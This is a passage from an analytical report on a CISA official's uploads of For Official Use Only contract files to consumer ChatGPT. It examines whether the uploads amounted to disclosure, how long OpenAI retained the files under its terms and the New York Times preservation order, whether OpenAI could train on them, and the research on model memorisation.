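This matters only if giving a file to OpenAI's computers counts as disclosing it. One can reasonably argue that it does not. Disclosing something usually means revealing it to somebody, and no person at OpenAI is known to have read the files. The government also hands sensitive papers to outside carriers every day. The DHS directive allowed employees to send FOUO documents by Federal Express and ordinary email, and nobody would say that an employee who used either had disclosed the contents to the carrier. If automated processing by a company were disclosure, every agency that used a commercial email or storage service would be disclosing its files whenever it used the service.

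The opposing argument starts with the DHS directive's definition of access as "the ability or opportunity to gain knowledge of information", which means a recipient can have access without reading anything. OpenAI had the file in a form that authorised staff could open. Its consumer terms also allowed training on chats by default, whereas a courier has no such right to use the contents of an envelope. DHS took a similar view of its own suppliers in its 2023 rule, which treats a spill of CUI onto a contractor's internal systems as an incident the contractor must report, even if no one has read it.

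The second argument is stronger under the DHS rules, which require employees to report even a suspected compromise, so the duty arises before anyone settles whether the files were disclosed in a stricter sense. It is less certain under the two statutes, because neither defines "disclose", courts tend to read ambiguous criminal laws in the defendant's favour, and no court appears to have applied either law to a chatbot upload. The Procurement Integrity Act also requires a *knowing* disclosure. An official who thought of ChatGPT as a tool, like a spellchecker, could say he didn't know he was disclosing anything, though that would be less convincing from someone with Gottumukkala's experience.

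Uploading a file to OpenAI does not publish it. A FOIA requester could not demand the files on the ground that they were now public, because courts ask whether the specific information is actually available to the public.

### Whether it matters that OpenAI sells to the government

OpenAI supplies federal agencies and has a commercial reason to keep their trust, so a defender of the uploads might call it a safe place for government files. The need-to-know test also covers people who assist in government work, and summarising a contract for an official is arguably assistance.

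Agencies clear a company to receive information for a particular service, under conditions set in a contract for that service. DHS's *3004.470-3 Policy* requires contractors to protect CUI on systems they operate for the department and wherever their employees may see it because of their relationship with DHS. The department applies its requirements through a contract clause, and it confirmed in 2023 that they do not apply without that clause. A personal ChatGPT account is an agreement between OpenAI and an individual, so unless the government had made an unusual arrangement, OpenAI would have had no DHS clause to follow and no signed non-disclosure agreement for those files. A private recipient also has no explicit legal liability for disclosing FOUO information, so the department would have had little recourse.

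OpenAI's government business could make the uploads worse. If CISA was buying AI services, OpenAI or one of its partners might have been a bidder. OpenAI's servers would then have held a competitor's prices, which OpenAI had a reason to want. The competitor could have complained, and perhaps challenged the award, even if no OpenAI employee had looked at the prices. Nothing published suggests that the files concerned such a purchase, but the reviewers at DHS should have checked.

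### The complaint that agencies mark too much

Critics have complained for two decades that FOUO covers too much. After the 2005 revision, the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, wrote to the Secretary of Homeland Security to object that the directive was overreaching, in *DHS Closes the Door on Accessing FOIA-able Information* (2005). In *DHS Secrecy Policy Reversal a Step Forward Says Union*, John Gage, president of AFGE, the largest federal employees' union, called the decision to keep the FOUO category "an invitation for injustice" and said it was unclear who could apply the label. But the 2004 text had specified that any DHS employee or contractor could mark information in the eleven listed categories, and that managers could mark other material too.

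CUI has attracted the same criticism. ClearanceJobs' *CUI the New Trap for Security Clearance Holders* (2023) describes CUI as an unwieldy system that some critics think agencies use mainly to hide information from the public. If the critics are right, Gottumukkala's files may have been harmless paperwork that someone marked out of habit.

Defenders of the FOUO marking can point out that it doesn't decide what the public gets to see, since FOIA officers must review a marked document on its merits. The directive also forbids using FOUO to conceal negligence or embarrassment, though that rule only works if it is enforced. The better argument for the marking is that contract files contain secrets that companies had to hand over to compete. If an official wrongly decides that a marking is unnecessary, those companies bear the financial risk rather than the official.

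Overmarking is a fair reason to doubt that the uploads did much harm, but it is a weaker excuse for uploading marked files, because DHS managers could have bad markings removed. The 2004 text let a manager responsible for the programme remove a FOUO designation, and the head of CISA would presumably have qualified. If Gottumukkala thought the documents were harmless, he could probably have had the label removed before he uploaded them. Removing it would have required someone to look at the documents first, though any protection the procurement laws gave to their contents would have remained.

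## How long OpenAI kept the files

If Gottumukkala never deleted his chats, OpenAI probably still has the files. If he deleted the chats in the summer of 2025, OpenAI probably still has their text, though perhaps not the contract documents. OpenAI ordinarily erased deleted chats within 30 days, but a federal court was then requiring it to keep deleted consumer chats.

### The terms in July and August 2025

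OpenAI updated its privacy policy on June 27, 2025, a few weeks before the uploads. The text is available as OpenAI's *Korea privacy policy* (2025). American users probably had the same terms, because the page has a section for residents of US states and sends only European readers to a different version.

The policy treats uploaded files as part of a user's content, like typed prompts. It sets no fixed period for keeping ordinary chats. OpenAI promises to keep personal data only as long as it needs the data to run the service or for other business purposes, such as security, disputes and legal duties. The only specific limit is for Temporary Chats, which OpenAI keeps for up to 30 days for safety purposes.

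In practice, users decide how long OpenAI keeps their chats. Lightcap (2025), then OpenAI's chief operating officer, explained in *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* that when a Free, Plus or Pro user deletes a chat, it disappears from the account at once. OpenAI then schedules it for permanent deletion from its systems within 30 days, unless it has to keep the chat for legal or security reasons. Deleting the whole account has the same effect. The rule is the same for all three plans, so it doesn't matter here which one Gottumukkala had.

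An uploaded file lasted as long as its chat. OpenAI's older help page *How do I delete files I upload?* instructs users to remove a file by deleting the chat where they uploaded it. Any passages ChatGPT has taken from the file stay available as long as the chat exists.

### What had changed by late 2026

OpenAI kept the 30-day rule. Its *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, current in late 2026, says that saved chats remain until the user deletes them, after which neither the user nor OpenAI's support staff can restore them.

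OpenAI has since changed its rules for files. ChatGPT can now save an uploaded document to a separate store called Library (Space on some accounts), and deleting the chat does not delete that copy. According to OpenAI's *File storage and Library in ChatGPT*, saved files stay in the account until the user deletes them, and OpenAI then has 30 days to erase them. Some users can restore a file in the meantime from a "Recently deleted" folder, according to OpenAI's *Library for ChatGPT*. OpenAI's *Data retention in the ChatGPT macOS app* describes a checkbox for deleting a chat and its files together.

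Library probably did not affect contract files in the summer of 2025. The older help page does not mention the feature, and its notice about "recent legal developments" almost certainly refers to the court order of May 2025, so OpenAI was still giving the older instructions after the order. It is unclear whether OpenAI copied earlier uploads into Library when it introduced the feature, so anyone clearing Gottumukkala's account today would need to check both Library and the chat history.

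Besides legal duties and security, OpenAI makes one more exception to the 30-day rule, for chats it has already "de-identified and disassociated" from the account. OpenAI's *Privacy designed with intelligence* says the company does this before using conversations to improve its models. If the account's settings allowed training, a de-identified copy could remain after the chat was deleted, and removing the user's name would not necessarily remove sensitive details such as a bidder's price. Lightcap's 2025 summary did not state this exception, but it linked to a page with further exceptions, so this one may already have applied.

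### The preservation order

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, alleging that the company had trained models on the newspaper's articles and that people could use ChatGPT to read them without paying. Other news organisations brought similar suits. The plaintiffs wanted evidence of what ChatGPT had shown its users, so they asked the court to stop OpenAI deleting chats. In January 2025 Ona Wang, the magistrate judge handling the exchange of evidence, refused to order OpenAI to keep all chats, but asked whether it could set aside or anonymise those that users had asked it to delete.

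The news organisations renewed their request in May, and this time Judge Wang agreed. On May 13, 2025, she ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be ..." until the court decided otherwise (Wang, 2025, *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*). OpenAI had to keep the data even if a user had asked for its deletion or a privacy law required deletion.

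In a letter dated the next day, OpenAI (2025) asked Wang to reconsider. It argued that users relied on deletion because they shared sensitive material with its services, such as "internal government documents." Wang refused on May 16. She was concerned that someone who had used ChatGPT to get around a newspaper's paywall might hear about the lawsuit and delete those chats, which would make the deleted chats differ from the ones OpenAI still had.

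At a hearing on May 27 she said the order was "not forever", according to Bloomberg Tax's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025). OpenAI (2025) then took its objection to Sidney Stein, the district judge in charge of the case. It said it already had tens of billions of chats, and that the news organisations had implicitly conceded that at least 99.994 percent of the data they wanted kept was irrelevant to their claims. Stein left the order in place on June 26. He ruled it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete chats because they may have been infringing copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data in IP Suit* (2025).

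The order was therefore in force on both dates reported for the uploads, in mid-July and early August. It covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, but not Enterprise or Edu. It also covered the API, which developers use to build OpenAI's models into their own software, except for customers whose contracts barred OpenAI from storing anything. Lightcap announced this publicly on June 5, so anyone at CISA who checked in July could have learned that Gottumukkala probably couldn't undo an upload by deleting the chat.

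OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted chats ended on September 26, 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York filed the terms, which the two sides had agreed, on October 9 as its *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI still had to keep what it had already set aside, except chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to keep saving data from accounts associated with websites listed by the news organisations. Most of these are news sites and none is a government domain, so registering with a CISA email address would not have brought an account under this requirement.

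On October 22 OpenAI added a note to Lightcap's post, confirming that it would store "limited historical April–September 2025 user data". The period probably starts in April, before the May 13 order, because chats that users had deleted from mid-April onwards were still within their 30-day deletion window on that date. The October order only requires OpenAI to preserve the saved logs and does not give anyone access to them, although a press report quoted in *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data* (Willison, 2025) said that they "would still be accessible".

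### Whether the order covered the documents themselves

Neither of Wang's May orders defines "output log data". Read narrowly, the phrase means only ChatGPT's answers. That would fit the order's purpose, since the news organisations wanted to know whether ChatGPT had reproduced their articles. But OpenAI kept users' prompts too. It told Stein on June 3 that it was preserving "text prompts and outputs", and that Wang had limited the order to what OpenAI was already able to do.

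On that description, OpenAI had to keep the questions Gottumukkala typed and any summary ChatGPT wrote, but it had no duty to keep a contract he attached as a PDF. It is unclear from the June filing whether "text prompts" included the text that ChatGPT's software extracted from the PDF for the model's prompt. OpenAI may store that text separately from the words the user typed.

Some evidence suggests that OpenAI kept files as well. Its notice about legal developments appears on the help page that explains how to delete uploaded files. Lightcap wrote that the Times wanted OpenAI to retain "all user content", and the privacy policy counts files as content. But the notice mentions only "certain services" and may have been a standard banner. Lightcap was also describing the Times's demand rather than what OpenAI had stored. The court filing is better evidence because a company has more reason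 to be exact with a judge than on a help page.

The likeliest outcome is that OpenAI erased a deleted PDF on schedule but kept the conversation about it, which may be just as sensitive.

### Four cases

For the table, suppose that Gottumukkala uploaded one document on July 15, 2025 and another on August 5. Suppose also that OpenAI followed its published terms, took the full 30 days to erase a chat, and set aside only the chats it would otherwise have erased.

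| What he did | July 15 upload | August 5 upload | Likely position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never deleted the chat | No date for erasure | No date for erasure | Chat and document still in the account |
| Deleted the chat the same day | Normally gone by August 14 | Normally gone by September 4 | Chat text still in OpenAI's legal archive; document probably gone |
| Deleted the chat on January 27, 2026 | Gone by February 26, 2026 | Gone by February 26, 2026 | Both probably gone |
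| Used a Temporary Chat and closed it the same day | Normally gone by August 14 | Normally gone by September 4 | Chat text still in OpenAI's legal archive; document probably gone |

If he never deleted the chats, the court order makes no difference, because it applied only to data that OpenAI would otherwise have deleted. The documents would have been on OpenAI's servers for at least 16 months by now.

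If he deleted each chat on the day of the upload, both deadlines fell before September 26, and OpenAI had to set the text aside instead of erasing it as usual.

This report uses January 27, 2026, the day Politico published its article, to represent any date after the order ended. A chat still in the account in late September 2025 was not due for deletion, so OpenAI had no reason to copy it into the archive. Deleting it later should have removed everything except a de-identified copy, if there was one. An official who waited until 2026 to delete the chat could therefore have had the whole conversation erased, although deleting it within minutes of the upload probably would have left a permanent trace.

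It is unclear whether OpenAI kept chats deleted between about August 28 and September 26, 2025, because the 30-day wait before erasure ran past the end of the order. The answer depends on whether its systems set chats aside when the user deleted them or only when erasure was due. This could matter for Gottumukkala, because DHS opened its review in August and telling him to delete the chats would have been an obvious early step. If he deleted them in the first weeks of the month, OpenAI had to keep the text, but if he deleted them at the very end, it may not have kept it.

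That summer, the court order required OpenAI to store even Temporary Chats, according to VentureBeat's *Sam Altman calls for 'AI privilege' as OpenAI clarifies court order*. The 30-day limit also applies only while a chat stays temporary. Under the late 2026 terms in OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, a user can save a temporary chat as a regular one, which has no time limit, and its files may go into Library.

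### The stored chats since October 2025

No public record shows that OpenAI has erased the April–September data or that the court has allowed it to. The lawsuit continues, and in early November 2026 the parties were waiting for a ruling on summary judgment, which can decide a case without a trial (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

OpenAI has handed over a different set of chats in the same lawsuit, but Gottumukkala's cannot be among them. The news organisations first demanded 1.4 billion conversations, according to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, and the dispute later narrowed to a sample of 20 million. OpenAI drew the sample at random from chats dating from December 2022 to November 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025), so even the newest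 chat was more than seven months old when he uploaded the first file. Wang also described the sample as "retained" logs, meaning chats OpenAI had kept in the normal course of business rather than those in the archive.

The district court upheld the demand for the sample on January 5, 2026, according to National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). OpenAI says it has complied after a process meant to remove or mask personal information, and that controls limit what the Times can copy or print.

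It is less clear whether the news organisations have ever searched the deleted chats. After OpenAI lost its appeal to Stein, beSpacific republished part of an Ars Technica report under the headline *NYT to start searching deleted ChatGPT logs after beating OpenAI in court*. But in its October 2025 note, OpenAI said it would not give the April–September data to the Times, the court or anyone else "at this time". Nothing public indicates that this has changed.

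The archive may also be missing material that OpenAI was supposed to keep, if accusations against the company are true. ABC News' *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026) reported that in July 2026 the news organisations accused OpenAI of hiding and destroying evidence and asked the court to punish it. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* lists the deletion of ChatGPT logs among the accusations. OpenAI had denied a similar charge in its letter of May 2025, saying that it deleted chats only in line with its longstanding practices. Its history of the lawsuit, with entries up to October 30, 2026, does not mention the motion or any ruling on it.

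### Who could open the archive

Lightcap wrote that OpenAI stores the archived chats in a separate, secure system, and that only "a small, audited OpenAI legal and security team" can open them, and only to meet legal obligations. His post does not give the team's size or name the auditor, and outsiders cannot check how often anyone has opened the chats.

These limits do not apply to a chat that the user never deleted. It stays in OpenAI's ordinary systems, where the June 2025 policy allowed outside suppliers to handle users' data for purposes such as hosting, customer service and safety monitoring. More people could probably have accessed a saved chat than a deleted one. The people who could access either kind are not known to have met the DHS need-to-know test.

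### Whether DHS could have had the files removed

No one has publicly answered Grassley's question about a removal request, but OpenAI's terms and the court order show what such a request could have achieved.

The simplest way to delete the files was for Gottumukkala to delete the chats himself. OpenAI also accepted deletion requests through a web form and by email if it could verify the requester's identity. An agent could submit a request with the user's signed permission, so a DHS lawyer could have done so if Gottumukkala agreed. The policy gives these rights to individuals, depending on where they live, and has no procedure for an employer that finds its documents in someone else's account. DHS could still have contacted OpenAI directly, and OpenAI would have had good reason to help because it sells to the government.

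OpenAI's terms do not promise anyone deletion in less than 30 days, but the company could presumably delete files sooner. If the order covered only prompts and outputs, OpenAI was free to delete the contract documents immediately.

Until September 26, 2025, OpenAI would have needed the court's permission to erase the chats, even if a federal agency had asked it to, and it still needs permission to erase any chats in the archive. DHS would have to persuade the news organisations to agree or the judge to make an exception. The court has made an exception before, for European users. It also rejected, on procedural grounds, a motion to intervene from someone who objected to the order's effect on people with no stake in the lawsuit. The court would probably be more receptive to the government, which could argue that a few conversations about CISA contracts have nothing to do with newspaper copyright.

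Deleting the chats too soon could have damaged the department's own review, because they were probably the best record of what Gottumukkala uploaded and what he asked ChatGPT to do with it. If he deleted them before the reviewers had copies, the only surviving text may be in OpenAI's archive. DHS or Congress could try to subpoena it. OpenAI's staff may open the archive to meet legal obligations, which would arguably include a subpoena.

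## Whether OpenAI could train its models on the files

OpenAI's consumer terms let it train on Gottumukkala's chats and files unless he had opted out or used Temporary Chat. Nobody has published his settings or any evidence that his material ended up in a training set.

### The terms in summer 2025

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2024) took effect on December 11, 2024 and probably still applied the next summer. They define "Content" as a user's input and ChatGPT's answers together, and allow OpenAI to use it to develop and improve its services. Users can opt out of letting OpenAI train models on their Content. OpenAI counted uploaded files as Content, so the permission covered a contract attached as a PDF as well as anything Gottumukkala typed.

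OpenAI's policies were hard to interpret, even for specialists. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) compared the policies that six American AI companies had in May 2025. Its text lists OpenAI among the companies that may train on uploaded files, but its summary table marks OpenAI's position on uploaded documents as "Not Specified". OpenAI has since been more explicit, and its help page *How OpenAI handles data in consumer services*, current in October 2026, lists "images and files" among the content the company may use, depending on the user's settings.

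A paid personal plan gave no extra protection from training. *Position* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) found that OpenAI trained by default on chats from both free users and paying Plus subscribers. OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, current in November 2026, lists the same default for Free, Plus and Pro.

Users also promise OpenAI that they have "all rights, licenses, and permissions needed" to provide their input. If the exception did not cover FOUO documents, Gottumukkala broke that promise when he uploaded them. The terms forbid input that needs a government licence for release or export, but they do not mention handling labels such as FOUO, so OpenAI had no stated reason to treat his files differently from anyone else's. Accepting the terms probably did not let him sign away the rights of a bidder whose prices were in a file, because the bidder had not agreed to them.

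### How the opt-out worked

The main control over training is a switch labelled "Improve the model for everyone", which is on by default. The setting covers the whole account, on phones as well as the web, and turning it off leaves existing chats in the user's history. Users can also opt out through OpenAI's privacy portal.

King and colleagues argue that most people never change a default like this unless someone prompts them. The default is therefore the best guess for an ordinary user, but a weaker one for the head of a cybersecurity agency who was using ChatGPT under a special exception. If the "DHS controls" in CISA's statement included account settings, someone may have turned the switch off before he started.

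OpenAI's wording on whether opting out of training covers existing chats has varied. According to *How your data is used to improve model performance*, an OpenAI help page current in mid-2026, only "new conversations" are excluded from training after a user opts out. OpenAI's *Data Controls FAQ*, which survives in a copy from late 2025, says that after a user opts out, their chats stay in the history "but they won't be used to improve ChatGPT". A user could reasonably take that to include old chats. OpenAI may have used the narrower wording elsewhere at the time, and it doesn't offer on either page to withdraw a chat it has already put in a training set.

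Mireshghallah and Li quote OpenAI's rule as it stood in 2025, which allowed OpenAI to train on a whole conversation if a user who had opted out rated any answer in it with a thumbs up or down. They add that choosing between two answers shown side by side has a similar effect. They call the practice deceptive, which is harsh given that OpenAI published the rule, but few people who had switched training off would expect a thumbs up to switch it back on for that chat.

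The rule still applies. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* (2026) omits it in the March 13 version posted among the company's policies. But the help page of the same name and the November 2026 data controls page both include it, so the omission was probably an inconsistency between two copies.

OpenAI did not train on Temporary Chats in 2025 and still does not. Under the late 2026 terms, if a user saves one as a regular chat, the account's training setting applies to it from then on. OpenAI may now also train on sessions in its Trusted Access programmes, which support more sensitive work, even when that setting is off. OpenAI says it does this to strengthen its safeguards against cyber misuse. This exception was not in the 2025 FAQ, so it is not relevant to the 2025 uploads.

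The table applies these rules to an upload in July or August 2025. Which row describes Gottumukkala's account is unknown.

| Setting | Could OpenAI train on the chat and file? | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Default, never changed | Yes | Whether OpenAI selected them |
| Opted out before the upload | No, unless he rated an answer in that chat | Whether a rating also released the attached file |
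| Opted out after the upload | Yes, at least until he opted out | Whether the opt-out covered chats he already had |
| Temporary Chat | No | Whether rating an answer overrode this |

### From a stored chat to a training set

"May be used" describes a permission. For the files to have been used, OpenAI also had to pick them out of an enormous number of eligible chats. The chance of training, the first factor in the chain set out earlier, therefore has two parts:

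P(training) = P(the settings allowed it) × P(OpenAI selected the chat, given that they did)

OpenAI has published nothing from which to estimate the second part. It has not disclosed what share of eligible chats it uses, how it chooses them, or how soon after a conversation it uses them. It also has not said whether it uses all of an attached file, only the passages ChatGPT read, or only the conversation about the file. ChatGPT had about 700 million users in August 2025, according to King and colleagues, so OpenAI had far more conversations than it needed for many purposes. But they also point out that developers are running short of new text from the web, which gives developers a reason to use more of what their customers write.

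*Privacy designed with intelligence* (OpenAI, 2025) gives the best description of the next steps and reflects OpenAI's practices as of August 2025, the time of the uploads. OpenAI said that before using ChatGPT conversations to improve its models, it separates them from the user's account and filters out identifying information. It also described a tool, Privacy Filter, that finds and masks personal details in training data. A contract that went through these steps would no longer be linked to Gottumukkala's login, and software would have searched its text for details about private individuals.

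People may also read some of the chats. King and colleagues found that OpenAI's policies in May 2025 provided for human review as part of model training. By October 2026, OpenAI listed four reasons its authorised staff and outside contractors could open a user's content: investigating abuse or a security incident, giving support, handling legal matters, and improving its models. Opting out removes only the last reason. In 2025, a person could read even a Temporary Chat, though only to monitor for abuse.

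OpenAI limits this access to people with a "need-to-know", meaning a need connected with OpenAI's work, while DHS uses the same term for a need connected with the government's work. A contractor hired to label conversations could therefore meet OpenAI's test without meeting DHS's test for seeing a FOUO document.

OpenAI sends "select portions" of content to contractors for annotation, which means labelling or rating text so that a model can learn from it. It has not disclosed whether the contractors see a chat before or after the software masks it, which could greatly affect what they see. King and colleagues cite reporters who interviewed contract workers reviewing chats for Meta, another of the six companies. The workers said they routinely saw identifiable information, and the reporters identified at least one person from the chats they were shown.

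OpenAI could train a model directly on the text of a conversation. It could also use a person's ratings to teach a model which answers people prefer, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. OpenAI's August 2025 description included feedback from users whose settings allowed it. The company could also train a model on synthetic data, which is text that a model writes for use in training. In *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed*, current in mid-2026, OpenAI describes using "information and our models" to generate such data, but does not specify whether that information includes users' chats. If it does, a chat could influence a new model without its own words being in the training set.

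### What masking would leave in a contract

Software that removes personal information looks for details about people, and most of what is sensitive in a contract concerns companies and money. Suppose a proposal contains this invented sentence:

> Dana Reyes of Quillmere Systems offers to monitor CISA's networks for $12.6 million; call her mobile on 202-555-0143.

After masking, it would probably read:

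> [Name] of Quillmere Systems offers to monitor CISA's networks for $12.6 million; call her mobile on [phone number].

The supplier, the customer, the service and the price are all still there. A rival bidder would lose almost nothing from the masking.

OpenAI released a version of Privacy Filter to the public in April 2026, so outsiders can check what it detects. The tool's model card (OpenAI, 2026) lists eight categories: private people's names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses and dates, plus account numbers and secrets such as passwords. None covers prices, company names or contract terms. OpenAI says it designed the tool to prioritize personal identifiers, "often preserving context that is not strongly person-linked", and recommends extra caution in government work.

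OpenAI's announcement includes an example close to a contracting file, a business email about a product launch. The filter masked both people's names, an email address, a phone number, the launch date and the number of a project file, but left the description of the planned rollout. On that evidence, it might mask a contract number or an award date but leave the terms of the deal. The filter found about 98 percent of the personal details in a standard test, but the test did not measure whether it could find commercial secrets.

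The public version may not match what OpenAI ran in 2025, because the company uses a version adapted to its own work. OpenAI could have trained that version to mask prices, but there is no sign that it did. In August 2025 it said the tool targeted personal information "like names, phone numbers, and emails".

A much simpler safeguard would be for OpenAI to discard any document containing the words "For Official Use Only", which the DHS sensors could be set to detect. OpenAI has not said whether it does this. Its privacy promises would not require it to, because they concern personal data, and a bidder's price is usually not personal data.

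### Why deleting the chat might come too late

If Gottumukkala deleted a chat before OpenAI copied it for training, the deletion probably kept it out of the training data. The copy in OpenAI's legal archive would not change that, because the company says it opens the archive only to meet legal obligations. Mireshghallah and Li write that the preservation order undermined users' opt-outs, but the court ordered OpenAI to store chats and did not permit it to train on them.

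If OpenAI had already made a de-identified copy of a chat, deleting the chat would not remove that copy. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) links this exception to users who allow training on their content, so it should not affect someone who had always opted out. The policy sets no fixed limit on how long OpenAI keeps such copies. Elsewhere, the company promises to keep training data only as long as "reasonably necessary", with periodic reviews.

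Once OpenAI has trained a model on the files, deleting every copy of them would not change the model. Their slight effect would be spread across many weights that later passages also changed, so engineers could not simply remove it. The sure way to undo it is to retrain from a version of the model that predates the files, this time leaving them out. OpenAI would be very unlikely to do this for one customer's files, though it could exclude them from the training data for its next model. An effect on the weights does not necessarily mean that the model could repeat anything from the files.

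King and colleagues report that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, has made three companies delete the personal data they had misused and the algorithms they had trained on it. None of the three was a large developer of language models.

### Whether OpenAI trains on chats in practice

King and colleagues reviewed 28 documents from the six companies and concluded that all six appeared to train on users' chats by default. They argued that when a developer says it "may" use chats in a certain way, readers should assume it does unless the developer explicitly rules that out. King was more cautious in an interview with Stanford University (2025), saying that sensitive information people share with ChatGPT "may be collected and used for training".

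OpenAI does train its models on ChatGPT conversations. Its mid-2026 help page says that ChatGPT "improves by further training on the conversations people have with it". OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111*, which the company published to comply with a California transparency law, also lists information from users as a source of training data. But this does not show that OpenAI trained on Gottumukkala's chats, since it could train on millions of others without using his.

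The new transparency laws will not close that gap. The law firm Goodwin (2026) examined the first California disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic, a rival developer, and found that neither company named specific datasets. European rules require more. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers must disclose whether they trained a model on data from users' interactions with their products, and describe the kinds of data and the products involved. OpenAI has published summaries under these rules, including *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) and another for GPT-6 Astra. But the rules require this information only for whole products, so even a fully compliant summary would not identify one customer's PDF.

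Other research suggests that privacy policies are unlikely to fill in the details. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) tracked developers' policies over time and found them long and written at a college reading level, but still highly vague. King and colleagues had to consult six separate OpenAI documents, and they found no details in any company's policies about how it stores and processes chats before training, or when it separates them from users' identities. Studies like these are good evidence of what companies have told the public, but the researchers had no access to the training data.

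### Records that could settle the question

Checking the account would be the quickest way to find out. If the training switch was off before the first upload, and Gottumukkala did not rate any answers in those chats, OpenAI was not entitled to train on the chats. The same would be true if he had used Temporary Chat throughout. The switch would show only its current setting, so investigators would need OpenAI's record of when it changed, if the company kept one. DHS might also have evidence, such as setup instructions for the exception or screenshots from the August 2025 review.

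If the switch was on, only OpenAI could say whether it used the files. It says it logs all access to users' content. If those logs go back to 2025, they could show whether a person opened the chats. OpenAI's records of how it assembled training sets might show whether it selected the chats for training.

Those records could be hard to search, because OpenAI deliberately breaks the link between a conversation and an account. DHS could get around this by giving OpenAI a distinctive phrase from each document to look for in its training data. OpenAI might object that it has promised not to re-identify such data. But the promise has an exception for legal requirements, and searching for a sentence from a contract is not obviously the same as identifying a person. DHS would also have to send OpenAI more text from the FOUO files, this time under an agreement about how the company could use it.

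## Whether other ChatGPT users could see the contents

Other ChatGPT users almost certainly could not look up Gottumukkala's files, because ChatGPT does not search one customer's chats to answer another's question. If OpenAI trained on the files, a later model could repeat something from them, but experiments suggest this is very unlikely for a document that appears in the training data only once. An outsider could see the files more directly through a shared link, a stolen password or a security failure at OpenAI, but no account of the CISA case mentions any of these.

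### What the press claimed

Politico wrote that anything uploaded to the public version of ChatGPT goes to OpenAI, "meaning it can be used to help answer prompts from other users", but did not explain how. This could mean that ChatGPT retrieves the files when another user asks about CISA, or that OpenAI uses them to train a later model that answers all users' prompts. OpenAI says it trains on some users' chats, but it has not described any system that retrieves one user's chats to answer another's prompts.

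TechCrunch adopted the training interpretation the next day in *Trump's acting cybersecurity chief uploaded sensitive government docs to ChatGPT*, where Whittaker (2026) wrote that an upload lets the model learn from the material, "potentially allowing its contents to be shared" with other users. This is clearer than Politico's version, and "potentially" is a fair hedge because training depends on the user's settings and on which chats OpenAI selects.

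Later versions left out more of the steps. SC Media's *CISA acting director reportedly uploaded sensitive documents to ChatGPT* shortened TechCrunch's point to training "potentially leading to its disclosure to other users". Coffman's claim that such information "becomes accessible to all" is unconditional. TechRepublic was more careful than any of them. It wrote that uploads may help improve other users' responses, and a model can improve without repeating anyone's document.

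In ITPro's *CISA's interim chief uploaded sensitive documents to a public version of ChatGPT*, Carl Wearn of the security company Mimecast said that after someone enters a contract into a public AI model, "control is lost in seconds", and that there is often no clear way to know where the data "may surface next". DHS did lose control of the files, since it could not retrieve them by itself, but that does not mean they will surface anywhere.

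### Live lookup and later repetition

While writing an answer, ChatGPT can search the web, the user's own files and, with some settings, the user's own earlier chats, but not other people's accounts. A stranger could get Gottumukkala's contract through such a search only if OpenAI's access controls failed or he had shared the file himself.

A paying user can build a custom version of ChatGPT, called a GPT, attach reference files to it and publish it. Anyone who uses that GPT can then get answers drawn from the files. Nobody has suggested that Gottumukkala built a GPT.

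A later model could repeat the text without a fault or any sharing, but only if it had been trained on the text, had memorised it and then received a request that brought it out, as described earlier. Any filter on ChatGPT's answers would also have to let the text through.

Exposure through training is also slow. Answering a question does not train the model, so the next day nobody could have extracted the contract from the model Gottumukkala used, whatever they asked.

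### Early research on memorisation

Language models can repeat text from their training data. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini and colleagues recovered more than 600 memorised passages from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes the recovered text as including "rare and sensitive content". Some of the passages came from a single document, though they often appeared many times within it.

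A second study by Carlini and colleagues, *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2023), found that larger models memorised more, as did models trained on more copies of a passage. The effect of extra copies was roughly logarithmic, so going from 10 copies to 100 added about as much memorisation as going from 100 to 1,000. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) found similar diminishing returns, and that models needed more than a few repetitions to memorise a passage.

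The best-known experiment on ChatGPT itself is in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, in which Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) recovered gigabytes of training text from several models. ChatGPT rarely repeated such text in normal use, but they found a way to make it do so 150 times as often. This showed that a chatbot's safety training does not remove what the underlying model has memorised.

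Nasr and colleagues did not show that ChatGPT repeats users' uploads. To confirm that ChatGPT was repeating training data, they looked for exact runs of at least 50 tokens, about 38 words, from its output in a large collection of text that developers were likely to have used. A private contract would not have been in that collection, so the researchers could not have confirmed it if ChatGPT had repeated one.

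### Text that appears only once

A model has far too little room to store everything it trains on. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models with 500,000 to 1.5 billion parameters (weights). They first used random strings, which have no patterns to learn, so a model could predict them only by storing them. The models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter, and more data did not raise that limit.

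Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits each, its parameters could hold about 29 billion bits, or roughly 0.002 bits for each token of training text. An equal share for a contract of 5,000 tokens would be

5,000 × 0.002 = 10 bits

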